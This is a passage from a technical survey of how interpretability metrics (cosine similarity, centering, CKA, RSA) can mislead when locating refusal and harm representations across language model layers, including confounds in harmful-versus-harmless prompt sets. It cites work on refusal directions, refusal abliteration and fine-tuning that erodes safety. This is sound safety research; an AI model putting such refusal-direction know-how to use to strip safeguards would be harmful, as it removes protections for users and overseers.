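The raw gap grows 25-fold between layers 5 and 20 and then drops, so the profile has a clear peak at layer 20 even though that layer does nothing special. Converting the cosines to angles reduces the variation to a factor of four, but the false peak remains. The corrected score that Chen and colleagues use in their work on over-refusal, which treats the two groups symmetrically, does worse here, growing almost fiftyfold. A difference-in-means direction would have a length of 3 at every layer, because the offset cancels in the subtraction.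 A linear probe would also be unaffected, since its decision threshold can compensate for a constant.

### What each correction discards

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections by comparing the corrected word similarities with human ratings on four standard datasets. Raw cosines matched the ratings much less well in the final layers, and earlier researchers had concluded from this that late layers specialize in prediction and lose word meaning. After correction, the late layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. A few outlier dimensions had distorted the raw scores and led researchers to a wrong conclusion about which layers represent word meaning.

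**Centering** subtracts each coordinate's average over the prompts, ideally at the same layer and token position. This removes only what the prompts have in common, which can't help distinguish them. An experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues supports this for massive activations. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead barely changed accuracy, so the model depends on their constant part, while the variation around it carries almost no information.

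Cosine's sensitivity to an added constant also affects other interpretability work. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well different scores match neurons to concepts, and added 1 to every activation. Cosine became almost useless, while the other scores were unchanged.

Centering can go wrong in several ways. Pearson correlation between two activation vectors subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates rather than the mean vector across prompts, so it would still give about 0.96 in the example above. Unequal group sizes also affect the result. With three times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, the grand mean moves toward the harmless group, and the centered gap in the example falls from 0.044 to 0.022. A correction described in a paper may also be missing from its code. *Ablating Archetypes* found that the public code for the method it examined left out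 the standardization that the original paper described.

Centering also doesn't correct for a coordinate that varies widely around zero. If the large coordinate in the example were +50 for half the prompts and −50 for the rest, regardless of harm, its mean would already be zero, so centering would leave it unchanged. Every pair would score about +0.96 or −0.96, depending only on whether the two prompts had the same sign in that coordinate. Roughly this happened in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean didn't help.

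**Standardizing** deals with such coordinates by also dividing each one by its standard deviation. It worked best of the four corrections, improving the match with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. But it discards the relative sizes of the coordinates, so a coordinate the model barely uses counts as much as any other. It also shrinks any coordinate that separates the groups strongly, because the separation adds to the standard deviation. In the example, the centered scores of ±0.022 become about ±0.007. If the same class difference were spread evenly over all 100 noise coordinates, the scores would stay at ±0.022.

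**Removing top components** means finding the directions along which activations vary most and deleting them. Timkey and van Schijndel tested a version that subtracts the mean and removes seven directions. It generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the result depended heavily on how many directions they removed.

This correction is risky for contrast sets because the difference between the groups may itself be a top component. In the example, the shifted coordinate has a variance of 3.25 after centering and all the other noise coordinates have a variance of 1, so deleting just the top component would remove the difference between the groups. Finding the components on ordinary text instead would reduce this risk.

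*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tracks how alike the posts of left- and right-leaning Reddit users are over time. In embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from the model DeBERTa, one direction accounted for 99.9 percent of the average cosine. After this direction was removed, the estimated difference between the groups was unstable, ranging from +15.1 to −2.3 standard deviations depending on the baseline period.

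**Rank-based similarity** replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector, then correlates the ranks, so no single coordinate can dominate. In the example, the coordinate of 50 ranks first out of 101 and contributes at most 0.03 to the score. Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranking improved results at every layer of every model, though often by less than standardizing did. But ranks discard magnitudes, so if harmful prompts raised the largest coordinate from 50 to 80, the score wouldn't change. Ranking also doesn't remove an offset spread over many coordinates, because such an offset gives all the prompts a similar rank order.

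*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared cosine with alternatives, including rank-based scores, on nine models whose embeddings have a few dominant directions. The best alternative beat cosine by 19 percent on average. Removing the dominant directions eliminated most of that advantage, which suggests the alternatives had mainly been compensating for those directions.

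### When large dimensions carry information

These corrections assume that the large coordinates carry no useful information. That is a safe assumption for a coordinate that stays constant across inputs, but one that varies a lot may carry information about those inputs.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks. They then tested how accurately each model's highest-variance dimension could predict the answers by itself, using a simple threshold. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9 to 79.7 percent in GPT-2, but from 83.6 to 69.4 percent in BERT and from 88.2 to 71.2 percent in RoBERTa. Some other outlier dimensions in these last two models did well, such as the one with the fifth-largest variance in BERT, which was almost as accurate as the full model on one task.

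So the coordinate that Timkey and van Schijndel would have corrected for can contain nearly all the information needed for a task. The two results are compatible because Rudman and colleagues tested models after training them on the task, which may have put that information there. Refusal training also modifies an existing model, so it could in principle encode refusal in an outlier dimension.

In newer models, the outlier dimensions of the last layer help predict the next word. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models, out of several thousand dimensions. Setting 12 outlier dimensions to zero in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2 to 41.8 percent, while zeroing 12 random dimensions had almost no effect. Gemma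 and OPT were exceptions, losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy when their outlier dimensions were zeroed. The outlier dimensions mostly favored very common tokens such as "the" and "in".

Refusals often open with a very common word, "I", so part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the last layer could lie in these coordinates, and deleting them would remove that part. But it may reflect the choice of opening word more than any judgment about harm. Macocco and colleagues also found that most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so no single list of coordinates to delete would suit every layer.

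Refusal doesn't seem to depend on only a handful of coordinates. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that it took 51 to 54 percent of the coordinates to account for 95 percent of the refusal direction's squared length in four chat models. They describe this as sparse, but a vector of random, normally distributed numbers would need about 55 percent. Deleting a few outlier dimensions would therefore probably leave most of the refusal direction intact, though one of them could still contribute more than an average coordinate does.

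### Refusal profiles after correction

No one appears to have published a refusal layer profile recomputed from centered or standardized activations. The profiles behind the safety-layers claim use raw cosines, as do more recent ones. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* converts cosines to angles, which reduces the effect of an offset but doesn't remove it, as in the example.

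*COSMIC* relies even more on raw values. It plots the cosine between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer and selects the 10% of layers where it is lowest, on the grounds that these probably represent refusal most strongly. In the example, this rule would pick layer 20. Shifting two vectors by the same amount changes the angle between them, so cosine depends on the origin, although *COSMIC* defends it as a measure that doesn't. *COSMIC* also reports abnormally high similarity in Gemma-2-27B-IT and suggests that a good refusal direction may be very hard to extract from that model. A large offset would produce the same high similarity without weakening the direction.

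*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) comes closer to a correction. At each layer, it divides the difference-in-means direction by the average length of the activations. Subtracting the means removes the shared offset from the direction, but the average length still includes it. In the example, the score would rise from 0.03 at layer 5 to 0.21 at layer 20, again with no change in the class difference.

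Direct evidence shows that a shared component can hide refusal in current chat models, though this evidence is not a layer profile. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) looks for the main direction in which alignment training changes a model's activations. At first, that direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39, because a shift common to all prompts dominated it. Subtracting the common shift raised the cosine to 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.86 in Gemma-2-9B-it and 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

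Anyone who still has the activations recorded for the existing refusal profiles could recompute those profiles without running the model again, because centering and standardizing use the same activations as the raw cosines.

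## What CKA and RSA compare, and how they mislead

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare how two sets of activations arrange many prompts relative to each other, whereas cosine similarity scores one pair of activations at a time. Comparing arrangements removes the shared offset in the usual forms of both methods, but it also limits what researchers can compare, and the scores have other distortions.

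### Comparing two arrangements of the same prompts

To compute linear CKA, a researcher records activations for the same prompts in two places, such as two layers of a model or the same layer of two models. Each place gives a matrix with one row per prompt, X for one and Y for the other. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, gives a simpler way to read the formula. One table contains the dot products between every two rows of X, and a second contains the same for Y. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as a long vector. It is 1 if the tables are proportional.

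RSA, which comes from neuroscience, uses tables of distances:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of dᵢⱼ(X) with dᵢⱼ(Y) over all pairs of prompts i < j

RSA has several versions. According to *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), some researchers correlate Euclidean distances directly (Pearson correlation) and others correlate their ranks (Spearman correlation). Some use cosines instead of distances, which makes the score depend on the shared offset again.

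A made-up example with four prompts shows both calculations. Two prompts are about computing and two are about chemistry, with one harmless and one harmful prompt on each topic. At an early layer, the first coordinate of each prompt's representation is −1 for harmless prompts and +1 for harmful ones, and the second is +1 for computing and −1 for chemistry. At a later layer, the first coordinate has doubled to ±2 and the second is unchanged.

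| Pairs of prompts | Distance, early layer | Distance, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same harmfulness, different topic (2 pairs) | 2 | 2 |
| Same topic, different harmfulness (2 pairs) | 2 | 4 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 2.83 | 4.47 |

RSA is 0.65 with Pearson correlation and 0.87 with Spearman. For CKA, YᵀX has 8 and 4 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 4 and 4, and YᵀY has 16 and 4. All off-diagonal entries are zero, so CKA is (64 + 16) / (√32 × √272), or about 0.86. The scores are below 1 only because the harmful prompts have moved further from the harmless ones, and a linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly at either layer.

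Neither score changes if someone rotates all the activations, multiplies them by one constant or adds the same vector to each (for RSA, this assumes Euclidean distances). Both change if someone stretches a single coordinate, as in the example. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. Two networks trained separately can store the same information in different coordinates, so a useful score should ignore rotations. But they also prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for almost any activations when there are at least as many coordinates as prompts. Safety studies usually have thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts.

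Ignoring rotations is less appropriate when comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of it, because their coordinates start out with the same meaning. If fine-tuning rotated a layer's harmfulness component into a direction that later layers don't use, the model could stop refusing while CKA at that layer stayed at 1.

### Three ways to pair the inputs

Each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y. In the four-prompt example, swapping the rows for the two chemistry prompts in one matrix cuts CKA from 0.86 to 0.17, although the activations themselves are the same. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that CKA between two layers of a robot-control model fell from 0.79 to 0.02 when the rows were shuffled.

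So neither CKA nor RSA can compare a list of harmful prompts with an unrelated list of harmless ones, because the prompts have no natural pairing and a different pairing would give a different score. Researchers have three options for the usual contrast sets.

CKA can compare activations for harmful prompts (X) with those for their harmless twins (Y), using matched pairs like those in XSTest. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses two other datasets of this kind, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. Close matching controls for other differences between the groups. But if harmfulness only adds the same vector to every prompt's activations, subtracting the column averages removes it and CKA is exactly 1. A perfectly consistent refusal direction therefore has no effect on the score, although a difference in means would find it. Twin-prompt CKA measures only how harmfulness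 changes the arrangement of prompts within each group.

**One set of prompts in two models.** Here X comes from a base model and Y from a tuned version, and the researcher computes CKA at each layer to see where tuning rearranged the prompts. If all the prompts are harmful, a shift that tuning applies equally to every prompt again doesn't change the score. If the set includes both harmful and harmless prompts, a shift in only the harmful ones lowers the score.

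**Activations and harm labels.** A table of harm labels can replace Y. For RSA, the distance between two prompts is 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses this form of RSA for word meanings, correlating each layer's similarities between words with a reference table. This comparison scores one layer of one model, so of the three options it comes closest to addressing where harmful and harmless prompts diverge.

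### What CKA with harm labels measures

With labels, linear CKA reduces to a short formula. Let there be n prompts, half of them harmful, and let y be a column with +1 for each harmful prompt and −1 for each harmless one. Its average is already zero. Putting y in place of Y gives

CKA(X, y) = ‖yᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · yᵀy)

The product yᵀX is the sum of the harmful activations minus the sum of the harmless ones. Each group has n/2 prompts, so this equals n/2 times the difference between the class means. If d is the distance between those means, the numerator is n²d²/4. In the denominator, yᵀy is n, and XᵀX is n times the covariance matrix C of all the activations together. The n's cancel, leaving

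CKA(X, y) = d² / (4‖C‖)

If a share s of the prompts is harmful, s(1 − s) replaces the 1/4. The numerator contains the squared length of the difference-in-means direction, while the denominator contains all the variation in the activations, including variation unrelated to harm.

| Layer | Harm coordinate | Topic coordinate | d | ‖C‖ | CKA with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer in the example | ±1 | ±1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
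| Later layer in the example | ±2 | ±1 | 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 |
| Early layer with topic tripled | ±1 | ±3 | 2 | 9.06 | 0.11 |

Tripling the topic coordinate cuts the score from 0.71 to 0.11, although harmfulness is just as easy to read as before. The score could therefore peak at the layer where a model represents harm most strongly or at the layer where it represents topic most weakly.

The score removes the false peak in the earlier five-layer example, where only a shared offset changed with depth. It is about 0.21 at every layer there, because a constant adds nothing to the covariance. But one outlier dimension that varies is enough to distort the score. If the large coordinate were +50 for half of each group and −50 for the other half, the score would drop to about 0.001.

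### Large changes in CKA without a change in function

CKA's best-established use is finding which layers of two networks correspond. Kornblith and colleagues report that it can match layers between networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier methods failed. Cui and colleagues also found, using five image classifiers, that each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. This is good evidence that CKA captures something real about layers, but matching layer 12 in one model to layer 12 in another doesn't show what either layer does.

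Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when part of a dataset moves. They take a set of activations, shift some of them by a distance c in any direction, and compute CKA between the original and the shifted copy. As c grows, the score approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (squared length of the unmoved points' mean / average squared length) × √D

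ρ is the share of points that do not move, at most one half, and all lengths are measured from the overall mean. D is the participation ratio, (trace of C)² / ‖C‖², which measures the effective number of directions along which the activations vary.

If the harmful half of a balanced set moves and the other half stays put, this limit simplifies to d²/(4‖C‖), the label score of the original activations, because once the harmful prompts are far enough away, the shifted table shows only which prompts moved. In the four-prompt example, CKA with the original layer can't fall below 0.71 however far the harmful prompts move. In the five-layer example, it would fall to 0.21.

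Refusal training could plausibly push harmful prompts further from harmless ones. CKA between the base and tuned models would then drop sharply at a layer where the only change was a clearer separation between the two kinds of prompt.

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial points. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although the arrangement of points within each cube had not changed. They then took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved one class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, while a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 percent accuracy.

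Moving just one of the 10,000 pictures could also lower the score, though it took a shift of thousands of units. Safety studies use far fewer prompts, but the formula gives a low limit for them too. Moving one ordinary prompt in a set of 200 gives a limit of roughly 0.03 when the activations vary along about 25 effective directions. One badly formatted prompt could therefore cause a sharp dip in a layer profile.

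In their last experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a small image classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers to match a chosen pattern. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9 percent to about 85.4 or 85.5. Other patterns they used were shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot. The experiment shows that two networks can behave almost identically and have very different CKA profiles. However, these changes took deliberate optimization, and Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter such problematic transformations.

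### High scores from similar inputs

The opposite error is also possible, because two pictures that look alike tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. The two tables then agree because of similarities between the pictures themselves.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNets, a common type of image classifier. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one, and compared their first layers on 20 pictures. CKA was 0.99 for the random networks, but only 0.95 for the trained network and a fine-tuned copy, which do process pictures in similar ways.

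Their correction estimates the part of each layer's similarity table that similarities among the raw inputs can explain, subtracts it, and computes CKA on the rest. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test, which measured how often each score distinguished pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 percent of the trained pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while corrected CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, even corrected CKA identified almost none. RSA did worse than CKA overall, both with and without the correction.

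Prompts have the same problem, because two questions about chemistry are likely to be close together in both a base model and its tuned version. This raises CKA whether or not the models treat harmful requests alike. Subtracting input similarities is also harder at the last token, where the layer-zero activations are identical for every prompt and so provide no input similarities to subtract. A researcher would have to build the table of input similarities from something else, such as the words in each request.

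### Too few prompts for the number of dimensions

Standard CKA is also too high when prompts are few and coordinates are many. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated matrices of random numbers. If each has N rows and P columns, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

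With 300 prompts and 3,584 coordinates, two sets of pure noise would score about 0.92. The diagonal of each table contains every prompt's dot product with itself. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these diagonal entries are much larger than all the others. This makes the two tables look alike even if the vectors are unrelated.

Real activations vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which makes the bias smaller. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the rows of n inputs as √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of directions on the two sides. With 30 directions on each side and 300 prompts, the chance level is about 0.10. The effective number of directions can differ between layers, so the chance level can too. The bias can therefore create differences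 between layers as well as raise the whole layer profile.

Murphy and colleagues saw this when they compared two image classifiers with human brain recordings. Standard CKA rose across the classifiers' layers, even when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the pictures. For one kind of recording, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal.

They recommend debiased CKA, which uses an estimator that excludes the diagonal and can range from −1 to 1. It gave about zero for random and shuffled data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) also ran a shuffling check on 25,000 samples and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) argues that the popular estimator is still biased when researchers record only some of the neurons. That is a bigger concern for brains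 than for language models, where researchers can record every coordinate. Debiasing doesn't help with outliers, shifted groups or similar inputs, since these also affect the off-diagonal entries.

### How the choice of prompts and distances affects the score

CKA measures how similar two sets of activations are on a particular dataset, and the score may change on another dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. If a pair of models had a very high or very low average CKA, its score stayed about the same across datasets, while scores for pairs in the middle varied much more. RSA gave similar results.

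In language models, the choice of text can change which layer stands out. *PRISM* (2026) compared base models with versions given an additional stage of training, using 200 prompts from each of three sources. In Granite-3.3, CKA fell furthest at the output layer on math problems. In LLaMA-3.1, it fell furthest on ordinary web text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that base and instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had similar activations across all layers on web text, but differed in later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. A difference on harmful prompts may therefore be a response to instructions in general.

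A band of layers can also stand out on every kind of text. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) computed CKA between neighboring layers of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. On all the datasets it used, the activations changed most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15. Shen Li and colleagues place the same model's safety layers at 6 to 14. A cosine gap that opens in the overlapping layers may therefore reflect a general change in how the model represents text, though the overlap doesn't refute their scaling experiment.

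CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances between prompts. Suppose one layer stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps their order. Every prompt still has the same nearest neighbors, but Shi, Han and colleagues prove that CKA can fall, in some cases close to zero. RSA with Spearman correlation wouldn't change, because it uses only the order of the distances. If CKA drops at a layer and this version of RSA doesn't, the layer may only have rescaled differences already present in the previous layer.

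### CKA and RSA in studies of safety tuning

Only two studies appear to have applied CKA or RSA layer by layer to safety training or its loss. Both compare how two versions of a model represent the same prompts. No one appears to have published a refusal profile based on twin prompts or harm labels.

The more detailed study is by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning that contained nothing harmful. Even so, the share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in the 3B model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the 7B model. To find the layers responsible, they computed CKA between the original and tuned models at each layer, once on the harmful prompts and once on 300 harmless ones from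 Alpaca. They then took the ratio

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that tuning rearranged the model's representations of harmful prompts more than those of harmless ones. This control is sensible because CKA alone would have singled out the last layer of each model, where the representations of both kinds of prompt changed a great deal. In the 3B model, the ratio was highest at layers 20 to 26, reaching 2.27 at layer 23. In the 7B model, Zhu and colleagues chose layers 15 to 19, with ratios of 1.25 to 1.50.

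These bands look less distinct in their full results. The 3B model also had a ratio of 2.21 at layer 6, which they dismiss as noise because CKA had barely changed there. That is reasonable, since a ratio of two tiny numbers is unstable. In the 7B model, however, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 had ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, higher than at layer 19, and CKA on harmful prompts had changed by 0.06 to 0.09. Where the band starts and ends therefore depends partly on how much CKA must change before one trusts the ratio.

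Zhu and colleagues used the standard formula with 300 prompts and 2,048 or 3,584 coordinates, so their CKA values are biased upward. The bias must be well below the worst case in late layers, because CKA fell as low as 0.46. But it could differ between the two prompt sets, which would distort the ratio. The harmful prompts come from ten categories with 30 prompts each, while the Alpaca prompts are a random sample of everyday instructions. If the Alpaca activations vary along more directions, their CKA is probably more inflated, which would push the ratio up. Debiased CKA and a shuffled control would settle whether the bias distorts the ratio.

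The ratio also leaves out part of what Zhu and colleagues were looking for. Within layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, tuning moved the activations for harmful prompts away from refusal by an average of 7.08 units, along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. CKA subtracts the average activation across the harmful prompts, so any part of the shift they all share has no effect on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to measure the shift separately.

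Linear probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with about 98 percent accuracy after tuning, so the fall in CKA doesn't mean that the models had lost the ability to recognize harm. Retraining with a penalty on movement along the refusal direction in the layers with the highest ratios made the 7B model about as safe as before, but the 3B model still fulfilled 18.7 percent of harmful requests.

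In the other study, *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared two chat models with altered versions of them. The altered versions fulfilled harmful requests at similarly high rates, but their CKA and RSA profiles across layers differed widely. Some versions stayed close to the original model in early layers and diverged later, while others differed from it much more throughout.

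## What else differs between harmful and harmless prompts

Even without these distortions, a metric would measure only how two groups of prompts differ. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands about weapons and hacking, and the harmless ones are mostly questions about cooking and grammar, a difference at layer 10 could come from the topic or the sentence type as easily as from refusal.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each attribute k of a prompt (it mentions a weapon, say, or is a question) adds its own vector vₖ to the activation at a given layer. If a share pₖ of the harmful prompts and a share qₖ of the harmless ones have that attribute, then

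difference in means = sum over all attributes of (pₖ − qₖ) vₖ

If 60 percent of the harmful prompts mention a weapon and 5 percent of the harmless ones do, the difference-in-means direction includes 0.55 times the vector for weapons. Each attribute's vector has its own layer profile, and the measured profile blends them all. An attribute cancels only when it is equally common in both sets. Adding more prompts from the same two datasets doesn't help, because the percentages stay the same.

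### Topic and vocabulary

Researchers still commonly draw harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated datasets. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 from Alpaca.

Differences in vocabulary between harmful and harmless prompts reach the last token only through attention, so they would produce the same kind of profile as those behind the safety-layers claim, which starts flat, rises and levels off. The shape alone therefore doesn't show whether the model distinguishes the prompts by harmfulness or just by subject.

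One control is to edit harmful prompts into harmless ones. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) does this with AdvBench prompts, using a language model to replace as few keywords as possible. Length and grammar stay nearly constant, but the replaced keywords are the alarming ones, so vocabulary still predicts harmfulness almost perfectly.

Another control is to match topics. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) sorts 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and matches each category with handwritten harmless prompts on the same subject. For example, the harmless prompts for the hacking category are about network administration and defensive security.

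Harmful and harmless prompts can be matched by topic without pairing each prompt with a counterpart. A difference-in-means direction depends only on which prompts are in each set, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages. Pairs are still useful for estimating how large a gap can arise by chance when topics are balanced, which researchers can do by swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs and recomputing the score.

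Matching can also remove too much. If any mention of explosives partly triggers a model's safety response, harmless prompts about quarrying will trigger some of it too, and the subtraction will cancel that part. This is one possible reason for the failure named in the title of the topic-matching paper, which describes an attempt to find directions that control refusal. So a gap that shrinks after matching wasn't necessarily spurious.

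*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates harm from alarming wording by varying them independently across four groups of 120 prompts: harmful prompts with and without a trigger word such as "hacking", harmless prompts that sound harmful, and ordinary harmless prompts. In a logistic regression, harmfulness multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170 and alarming wording by about 9. In the middle layers, the refusal direction was closer to the direction for harmful content (absolute cosine 0.34) than to the direction for wording (0.13). All the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones do, so the estimate for harm includes the effect of any other difference between the datasets and may be somewhat too high.

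### Length and form

Prompt length matters most for scores that average over tokens, where it can create a gap between harmful and harmless prompts from the first layers on. Matching the two sets for length removes the problem. A quick check is to compute the AUROC of length alone as a predictor of the label. If it is 0.90, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 predicts the label only slightly better than length does.

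The grammatical form of a prompt can produce an even more misleading profile. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-VL-27B three versions of the same harmful proposition: a statement, a question, and the question followed by "Yes". Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 32 of the statements, 9 of the questions and 21 of the affirmed questions.

A simple classifier that assigns each activation to the nearest group average identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer. The forms are therefore almost perfectly separable from layer 1, long before the model could plausibly have computed any decision. Xu and colleagues conclude that separation alone cannot explain refusal.

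The link to refusal strengthens in much later layers. A refusal direction, the difference in mean activations between refused and answered prompts, was computed at each layer and tested on held-out prompts. Its AUROC first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. From layer 46 on, the direction from statement to question had a cosine similarity of about −0.6 with the refusal direction, so rephrasing a statement as a question moved the activation away from refusal.

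The model refused statements most often, so a prompt's form predicts refusal. But ranking all 324 prompts by form alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.65, so the late values must also reflect something else. That could be the content of the propositions, because the model may refuse the most offensive ones whatever their form. Comparing refused and answered versions of the same proposition would rule out this explanation.

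Xu and colleagues also intervened on 13 sets in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. They copied activations at the last two token positions from the statement into the run on the affirmed question, one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the scores for the reply's first token toward those for the statement. The median shift was at most 3 percent up to and including layer 24, 40 percent at layer 37, and 87 to 89 percent at layers 51 to 60. It was 100 percent at layer 64, but only because the last layer's activations directly determine those scores. The weak early effect doesn't prove that early layers are irrelevant, since attention in later layers can bring back the original information from tokens the researchers didn't change.

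### Templates and token position

The last token of the user's request is a word in some prompts and a punctuation mark in others. If harmful prompts usually end in a word and harmless ones in a period, activations at this position will differ between the two sets from layer zero onward. Ending every request with the same punctuation mark removes this difference.

The chat template makes the last token of the whole prompt identical for harmful and harmless prompts, but activations at that position vary along fewer effective directions than at content tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the participation ratio, or effective number of directions, at the template token where four chat models commit to a reply. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 there, and more than 33 at content tokens in the three models for which the paper reports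 both.

With so few effective directions, unrelated signals overlap by chance. In OLMo-3-7B, two random directions in the full activation space typically have a cosine of 0.012. At the template token, the 95th percentile of chance cosines is 0.41 in a simulation that matched the activations' actual variation. A cosine of 0.3 between a refusal direction and another direction at this token is therefore no evidence that the two are related.

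Measuring at a single position can also miss part of the signal. In seven cases where the model refused a statement but answered the question, Xu and colleagues copied layer-52 activations from the question's run into the statement's run. Copying them at only the final position removed refusal in four cases, while copying them at all 22 positions from the punctuation mark onward removed it in all seven. A layer profile should therefore include a separate curve for each of several positions.

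A model may also represent prompts similarly because they share a sentence pattern. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this by building 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains one request that a model should refuse because it lacks the information to answer, such as a question about a fictional person, and one that it should refuse for safety. The two share a topic and sentence pattern, and each is paired with a minimally edited control that the model should answer. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six of their models behaved as intended. The models were Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models and versions of them with further refusal training.

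Son and colleagues first compared the cosine between the two refused prompts with the cosine between the two controls. The controls were more similar at every layer of every model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the cosine was 0.938 for the controls and 0.898 for the refused prompts. Son and colleagues wrongly take this as ruling out shared templates as the explanation for the similarity. If the template explained everything, the controls would be at least as similar as the refused prompts, as they were here.

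More convincingly, they then subtracted each control's activation from that of its refused partner, which cancels whatever the two share, including the sentence pattern. They averaged these differences over the sets to get one shift for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. The cosine between the two shifts rose through the early layers and peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model.

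The knowledge refusals aren't supposed to involve harm, so this shared shift is better evidence of a signal for refusal itself than a harmful-harmless contrast could provide. But both kinds of edit replace an unusual target with a more ordinary one, which may shift activations in a similar way whether or not the model refuses. Pairs with the same kind of edit in which the model answers both versions would show how much of the shift comes from this replacement.

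Son and colleagues also report that the part of the shift specific to knowledge refusals emerges sharply only in the final layers. They measured it with unscaled activations, which tend to grow with depth, so this growth may explain some of the late rise. Using probes, they found a difference between the two kinds of refusal much earlier. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, and this gap was already present in the early layers.

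### The variety within each set

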